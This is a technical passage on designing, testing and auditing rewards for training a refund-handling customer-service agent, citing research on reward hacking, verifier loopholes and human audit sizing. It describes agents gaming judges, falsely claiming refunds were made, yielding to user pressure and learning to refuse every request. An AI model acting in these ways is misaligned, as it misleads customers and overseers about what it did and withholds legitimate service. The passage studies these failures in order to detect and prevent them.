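A stronger judge makes a rubric harder to exploit, but not impossible. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judging its answers against a rubric. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. Three frontier models then checked whether the answers met those criteria. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were wrong.

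| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the stronger judge, the share didn't grow during training, but it never came close to zero. A test before training would have made the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, look tolerable, because it wrongly credited only 10.3% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. The share measured during training has a different denominator, but it is more relevant because it describes what the model is learning to do.

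Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. A refund judge would make this mistake if it credited "gives the delivery date and the time limit" to a reply containing only the date. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, as a refund judge might if it took "your case is now closed" to mean that no refund is coming. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but less specific than the criterion required, such as a general remark about return policies.

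A developer can address the first problem by splitting each criterion into single facts. Requiring the judge to quote the sentence that meets each criterion should help with the second. Anthropic also recommends scoring each aspect of a reply with a separate judge and letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide.

Better judging can't fix a rubric that leaves out important faults. In the medical experiment with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding a fault. One-sided rubrics plausibly caused the decline, but the evidence is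 correlational and each setup had only one training run.

A rubric for refusals should give substantial weight to what the agent must not say. It could penalize the agent for promising money or for suggesting without evidence that a manual review will reverse the decision. An agent could avoid both faults by saying nothing, so it should get credit for avoiding them only when its reply also gives the decision and the reason.

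### Predicting success when the goal is unknown

The Cambridge researchers who trained the restaurant-finding systems worked on a similar problem. Their objective check relied on the tasks they assigned to paid users, but a program would have no record of what real customers wanted. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network to predict task success without being given the user's goal.

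The researchers first collected 18,000 conversations with a simulated user whose goals they knew, and labelled each one by whether the system had met the goal. The network learned to predict this label from a record of each turn, which included the user's apparent request, the system's estimate of what the user wanted, and the system's response. The simulated user asked for everything in its goal, so a network could predict the label if it could tell whether the system had provided what the user asked for. On new simulated conversations, every version of the network trained on this data was more than 93% accurate.

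Su and colleagues then used the network's predictions as the reward while the system learned from paid users. A comparison system, which used the group's existing method of discarding disagreements, needed about 850 conversations to get 500 it could learn from, while the network's system learned from all 500 of its conversations. In 600 further test conversations, users rated 89.5% as successful with the network's system and 84.9% with the comparison system. The standard errors were 1.7 and 2.2 points, so chance could explain the difference, but the network's system needed about 350 fewer conversations and showed no sign of worse results.

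The researchers had no service to attract real customers, so the users in the experiment worked on assigned tasks, which the network couldn't see. The experiment therefore shows that the network could work without seeing the user's goal, but not that it could handle people who change their minds or want something unusual.

The developer of a refund agent could copy the idea by training a predictor on tasks with a reliable state check and using it on tasks without one. This should work best when the user only asks a question, because the evidence of success is in the conversation, as it was when the restaurant system gave out a phone number. It is less suitable for tasks where the agent should refuse a refund, because a predictor trained mostly on successful refunds may learn to treat any conversation that ends without one as a failure. The agent could also learn to exploit the predictor,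 as with any other judge.

### When only the user verdict is left

The simulated user's verdict is the last resort. It is reasonable for advice on matters of taste, such as which colour to choose in an exchange, because good advice there depends partly on the customer's opinion. But when the agent should refuse a request, using the verdict as the reward encourages it to give in or lie.

Agents are vulnerable to customer pressure even without such a reward. In the healthcare part of *AgentOrca*, Li and colleagues had a simulated user repeatedly try to persuade the agent to break the rules. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 81.7% to 53.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51.2% to 25.6%. Newer models may resist better, but training on the customer's approval would push any model towards giving in. If that approval is the only evidence about a refusal, it is safer to leave the task out of training.

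### Mixing checked and unchecked tasks

If an agent trains only on valid refunds and never on requests it should refuse, it may learn to grant every request. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization", citing a model that searches the web for almost everything because its tests only covered cases where it should search. But refusing is usually easier than completing a refund, so training on both can teach the agent to refuse too often.

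GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task, so a generous reward on one task doesn't directly draw the agent away from another. Easier tasks can still gain influence, because the agent learns only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose a batch contains 32 refunds, on which the agent succeeds 10% of the time, and 32 refusals, on which it succeeds 50% of the time, with eight attempts at each task. On average, all eight attempts fail on about 14 of the refunds, so the agent learns from only 18 of them. Nearly all the refusals have mixed results, so they make up about 64% of the tasks that affect training, although they are only half of the batch.

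Scaling down the reward for refusals wouldn't change this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. The developer can instead include fewer refusals, or multiply their advantages by, say, 0.5 after normalization. The same adjustment makes sense for tasks that depend on a judge, since their rewards are less reliable.

The most useful protection is to pair each task that calls for a refusal with a matching task in which the agent should act. For example, the customer sends the same opening message in both, but the item arrived 45 days ago in one and 12 days ago in the other. The 12-day version is refundable and has an ordinary state check. Because only the database distinguishes the two, the agent has to look up the delivery date to do well on both.

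*AgentAbstain* pairs its tasks in this way and reports how often an agent passes both. An agent that always refuses would pass half of the tasks but none of the pairs, and one that decides at random would pass about a quarter of the pairs. The benchmark also measures how often an agent correctly holds back in pairs where it completed the other task, which separates restraint from inability. Li and colleagues generated variants of this kind for an average of $0.014 per test case by changing which conditions were met and having GPT-4o write a matching request and database.

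The refundable twins of the refusal tasks should be in the training run from the start. Once an agent refuses every time, it succeeds on every refusal task and fails every twin. Every advantage is then zero, so GRPO can't correct the habit. The developer should track how often the agent refuses valid refunds and intervene while some attempts at the twins still succeed.

Both kinds of task can use the same gate, with a stricter test replacing s for refusals. For the late refund, the agent would pass only if it looked up the delivery date before replying, filed the correct reason code, and changed nothing else in the database. If the honest agent files the correct code, the four attempts in the opening table earn 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, and only the honest refusal has a positive advantage. The simulated user can still add 0.3 by confirming that the agent clearly explained its decision.

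An agent could still do all of this and then tell the customer that the money is coming. So the test should also require a judge, given the true answer, to confirm that the message refuses the refund. The judge can only withhold the reward here, so an agent that persuades it gains nothing unless the lookup and the record are also correct.

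## Testing the joined reward before and during training

A developer can find many faults in a joined reward before training by scoring behaviour whose correct verdict is already known. The easiest tests use scripted agents, short programs that repeat one bad behaviour in every episode. If one of them earns a good reward, an agent in training can learn to earn it the same way.

### Scripted agents that should fail

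This table gives the expected results for five scripted agents and the reference solution. The u, s and gate columns are for the valid $40 refund. The last column shows the results for the late refund, which the agent should refuse, if the state check only compares databases.

| Agent | u | s | Gate, s(0.7 + 0.3u) | Gate on the late refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
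| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Always claims success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Always transfers to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Makes the right change, then cancels another order | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the valid refund, the gate rewards only the reference solution. On the late refund, the agent that makes the false promise again receives the highest reward, and the stricter test for refusals should reduce the rewards of all five scripted agents to zero.

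Any score that differs from the table helps locate the fault. If the agent that cancels another order earns 1 on the valid refund, the state check checks only for the refund. If the transferring agent gets u = 1, the simulated user is treating a handover as a solution, and its question needs rewording. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of statistical analysis, required before release that every reference solution score 1.000 and that an agent that did nothing score 0.000.

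Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using the scoring program of a data-collection benchmark. Invented records scored 0.987, exactly the same as the correct records, and an empty file with well-organized documentation scored 0.648. The program graded the agent's report about its data and never compared the data with the truth.

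Another useful script looks up the delivery date, files the late-return code and refuses the refund, whatever the date is. It should pass every task in which the refund request is late and fail every matching task in which the item is still refundable. Its average reward over the whole task set is the reward an agent could get by refusing everyone, so an agent whose reward levels off near that figure is worth checking for this behavior.

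### Altered reference solutions

Scripted agents fail in obvious ways. To test finer distinctions, the developer can take a reference solution that passes, change one thing, and see whether the verdict changes as it should. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

For the refund, the reward should reject a solution that sends $39.99 or $40.01 instead of $40, sends the money to a gift card, or issues the refund twice. It should accept a solution that looks up the order twice or words its explanation differently. Testing these valid variations matters as much as testing the faulty ones, because a reward that rejects every solution would pass a test made up only of faulty ones.

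*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applied the method to two benchmarks whose checks also serve as training rewards. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses business software in a browser. Abrich edited correct runs to leave out work, change a value or add something nobody requested. The checks rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work. The other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value.

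Unrequested changes passed the checks much more easily. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to three coworkers. A run that sent the last request twice still passed, because the tests matched each request to a coworker but didn't count the requests. Six runs with duplicates passed in AppWorld, and 36 runs that filled in an extra field passed in WorkArena when the check ran once, after submission. In AppWorld, requiring the exact number of new records rejected all six runs with duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

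Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checking programs, so the counts don't measure how common such gaps are. Agents do make this mistake in practice. Of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call, though all 29 failed for one reason or another. τ²-bench may be less prone to such gaps because it compares whole databases. Abrich reports that Sun (2026) altered final states in τ²-bench and two other benchmarks, and that the benchmarks' checks missed ten harmful changes, all in ToolSandbox, one of the other two.

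An altered solution may not be wrong in the way its author intended. In 39 AppWorld runs, a solution that repeated its last call passed the check, but in 33 of them the repeat added nothing to the database. The developer should therefore read the final database separately before deciding that the check is faulty. The list of expected failures can also be incomplete. In *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents in changing environments, one altered record correctly failed a test missing from that list.

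Tests of a numerical limit need to include values on both sides of it. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a set of alterations that includes errors of 0.5 to 10 times the allowed tolerance. The check accepted 3 of 800 invalid cases and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends running a strict and a permissive version of a check on the same outputs and reading the cases where they differ. For the refund agent, those cases would include most of the valid alternatives that the target states omit.

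The simulated user's verdict, u, also needs testing. The developer can take a finished conversation and replace only the agent's last message. A clear confirmation of the $40 refund should give u = 1, and "your case is now closed" should give u = 0. If the simulated user sees the state difference, even a confident confirmation should give u = 0 when that difference is empty.

### Predicting which weakness training will find

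These tests will probably find more weaknesses than a developer has time to fix. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found a way to predict which one the agent will exploit first during training. They multiply how often the untrained agent produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The product, called *exposure*, is the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step.

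Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, using a language model as the only judge. They studied 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. The model almost never produced these on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so before GRPO they fine-tuned it on data containing each pattern at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. Varying the rates between runs separated the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of the judge's leniency.

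The agent learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false accept rate in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. Six further runs used two patterns chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures, false accept rate or frequency, predicted different results. Exposure predicted correctly in all six. When training was repeated with a rule blocking one pattern, exposure predicted the next pattern exploited in three of four runs.

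In the main runs, exploitation happened only on hard problems. Few attempts at these problems earn a reward, and GRPO gave each wrongly accepted answer about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

The method is easy to apply to the refund agent. In this invented example, the reward is the user verdict alone:

| Pattern | Per 1,000 episodes | User approves | Undeserved rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
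| Plain false promise | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| False promise with an invented reference number | 5 | 98% | 4.9 |

The invented reference number is more convincing, but an agent in training would probably learn the plain promise first. The gate reduces both figures to zero on valid refunds, but not on late refunds that have only a database check. Measurements of exposure should therefore use the complete joined reward and cover hard tasks separately.

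Lyu and colleagues tested one small model on maths, with patterns they had planted. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In four of the six runs with pairs of planted patterns, the model first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often, and in three of those four the other pattern later took over. Fixing the weakness with the highest exposure is a good start, but the developer then has to measure exposure again.

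### Which errors do damage

Some errors in a reward matter much less than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked an action. A program could identify exactly which facts had determined each decision, so they could score every explanation exactly. They trained the model on deliberately flawed versions of this score, then used the exact version to evaluate the results. The model started at 0.731 out of 1. Where two figures are given, they come from two training runs.

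| Reward used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated policy, with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model extracts the cited facts | 0.865 |
| Similar facts treated as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% random errors in reading each fact | 0.821 |
| Only the decision checked | 0.714 |
| No penalty for citing irrelevant facts | 0.692 |
| 15% random errors in reading each fact | 0.678, 0.648 |
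| Any list containing enough facts accepted | 0.667, 0.639 |
| 30% random errors in reading each fact | 0.641 |

The overgenerous rewards taught the model to pad its explanations. When any sufficient list of facts earned the reward, the model ended up citing about eight, in one case where only three mattered. Its reward kept rising while its true score fell. When only the decision was checked, nearly every attempt passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

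Despite the paper's title, heavy random noise did about as much harm as generosity. The 15% noise rate applied to each of ten facts, so it spoiled about 80% of the explanations. Unlike generosity, noise also lowered the measured reward, which a developer would notice. The errors that did little harm changed the size of the reward but mostly kept better explanations ahead of worse ones.

The result for generous rewards held up fairly well in a second implementation. Accepting any sufficient list lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. The drops were only 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 originally, and nobody has explained why they were smaller.

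Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of damage partly from a reward's *selection error*, the probability that the reward prefers the worse of two attempts, counting ties as half. To calculate it for the refund, we can compare four endings, which form six pairs. From best to worst, the endings are a complete success, an unexplained refund, an honest admission that the refund failed, and a false promise. We assume the customer approves only the complete success and the false promise.

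| Rule | Selection error |
|---|---|
| Gate, with a penalty for confirmed false claims | 0 |
| Gate | 0.08 |
| State check alone | 0.17 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Both must pass | 0.25 |
| Either may pass | 0.42 |
| User verdict alone | 0.50 |

The state check and the weighted sum have the same error for different reasons. The state check produces two ties, so the agent misses two chances to learn. The weighted sum ranks one pair in the wrong order, putting the false promise above the honest admission. This mistake is more dangerous because it rewards something the agent can easily do. A wrong target state also reverses rankings on its task, so it isn't one of the harmless errors in the experiment.

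### Tracking the four outcomes

Once training starts, the average reward can hide a problem. Suppose these are the shares of episodes at two points in a run:

| | u = 1, s = 1 | u = 1, s = 0 | u = 0, s = 1 | u = 0, s = 0 | Average gate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.54 |
| Later | 33% | 20% | 30% | 17% | 0.54 |

The average hasn't changed, but complete successes have become rarer and approved failures have doubled. The developer should plot all four shares separately for each kind of task. *CXBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark for regulated industries, similarly keeps its outcome and process verdicts separate and counts episodes that pass only on outcome.

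A change in the four shares can come from the agent, the task or the simulated user. Some patterns help to tell them apart:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved failures rise across many tasks, and more messages report refunds that the tool log lacks | The agent is exploiting the user verdict | Read a sample, then withhold or penalize the reward |
| Both signals pass more often, but reviewers find no more real successes | The agent is exploiting an error that both signals share | Compare the passing episodes with earlier ones |
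| Nearly every attempt at one task fails the state check in the same way | The task is broken | Replay the reference solution and inspect the target state |
| The user verdict changes on conversations that haven't changed | The simulated user has drifted | Check its model version, prompt and settings |

As the exploit-probability example showed, a rise in approved failures is only a reason to look.

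A fixed set of 200 finished conversations works well for detecting drift while the agent changes. The simulated user judges them all again every 50 training steps. Having it judge them twice at the start shows how many verdicts change by chance, and a clear increase over that number means the simulated user has changed. Rerunning the scripted agents also tests the simulated user's behaviour during the conversation, for example whether it has started to give up too early.

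A broken tool can make an honest agent look dishonest. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in a medical benchmark that reports success without writing anything. A refund agent using such a tool would honestly report a refund, the customer would approve, and the state check would fail. The tool log distinguishes this from a lie because it contains a successful call if the tool is broken but not if the agent made up the refund.

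It is worth checking in every episode whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared this simple check with language-model judges on τ²-bench. The check caught all 11 episodes in which human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

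The rule has an advantage over the judge because it uses information from the task's author about whether to expect a change. But it would also miss a refund to the wrong card, so it can't replace the state check. Im's main judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when run twice, yet agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of episodes. Stable verdicts on the 200 saved conversations therefore show that the simulated user hasn't drifted, but not that its verdicts are correct.

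### What the training record cannot show

Plotting cannot show which of the episodes that passed both signals were really failures. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume that a *verifier*, which is any program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, never rejects a correct one.

The argument compares a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with a world where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the agent receives the same updates and produces the same answers. The training records, including the gradients, are therefore identical. Any alarm that relies only on those records must go off equally often in both worlds, so it either raises false alarms in the first or misses errors in the second.

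For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone is guaranteed to work. Such a correction might make wrong answers rarer in one world, but those answers are correct in another world that fits the same record.

This limits what can be guaranteed, but it doesn't mean that every monitor will fail. Moya and colleagues point out that knowledge of the task can rule out some possible worlds. A developer who knows that a refund requires a refund call can reject an empty promise, however much the customer liked it. The state check supplies this kind of knowledge about the user verdict. But once a developer combines the two into one reward, the argument applies again to whatever that reward accepts.

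How much the second signal helps depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If the user verdict accepts a share f_u of failures, the state check accepts f_s, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on failures, the share that passes both is

f_u f_s + ρ √(f_u(1 − f_u) f_s(1 − f_s))

In the invented sample of 1,000 labelled episodes, f_u is 52.5% and f_s is 27.5%:

| Correlation, ρ | Failures that pass both | Share of the state check's false accepts that the user catches |
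|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 47.5% |
| 0.36, as in the sample | 22.5% | 18% |
| 0.59, the maximum at these rates | 27.5% | 0% |

Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit, and adding more models that read the same conversation is unlikely to restore it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges were worth about two independent votes, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap. A payment record or a human label adds more because it comes from different evidence.

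Moya and colleagues also tested the effect of training on such labels. They trained a small model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, which made cheating easy. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

They then labelled some or all of the accepted answers with their true verdicts and adjusted each update to push the model away from the known errors without slowing the rise in acceptance. When every accepted answer was labelled, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were labelled.

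If 60% of the 1,024 customer-service episodes in a training step pass, labelling a quarter of those passes by hand would take about 28 hours. Only a program could supply labels at that rate, but human reviewers can still tell the developer whether to stop the run.

### Sizing a human audit

The most important number for reviewers to estimate is the share of episodes passing both signals that really failed. In the invented sample it was 15%. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, reviewers need about

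n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.15 and a margin of five percentage points, this gives

n = 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05² = 196 episodes

At 10.8 minutes each, the episodes would take about 35 hours. A margin of ten points would need only 49 episodes, or about nine hours, but it couldn't distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%.

The formula assumes independent episodes, but attempts at the same task tend to share errors. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a maths checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem, although differences in difficulty may explain part of it. With m attempts per task and a correlation of r between their errors, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1)r times as large. If r is 0.53 and reviewers read four attempts at each task, they need to read 508 episodes instead of 196, which takes about 91 hours.

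Reviewers should also read smaller random samples from the other three groups. Auditing only failed episodes, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* does, misses false accepts, and auditing only passes misses false rejects. Reviewers can use episodes picked for looking suspicious to help diagnose faults, but should leave them out of the estimate.

The reward needs to be audited during training as well as before it, because the agent's failures change. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Two audits of 196 episodes each, one early and one late, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 15% to 25% with a one-sided 5% test. For a fair comparison, reviewers should use the same definition of success both times and label the early and late episodes in mixed order, without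 knowing which are which.
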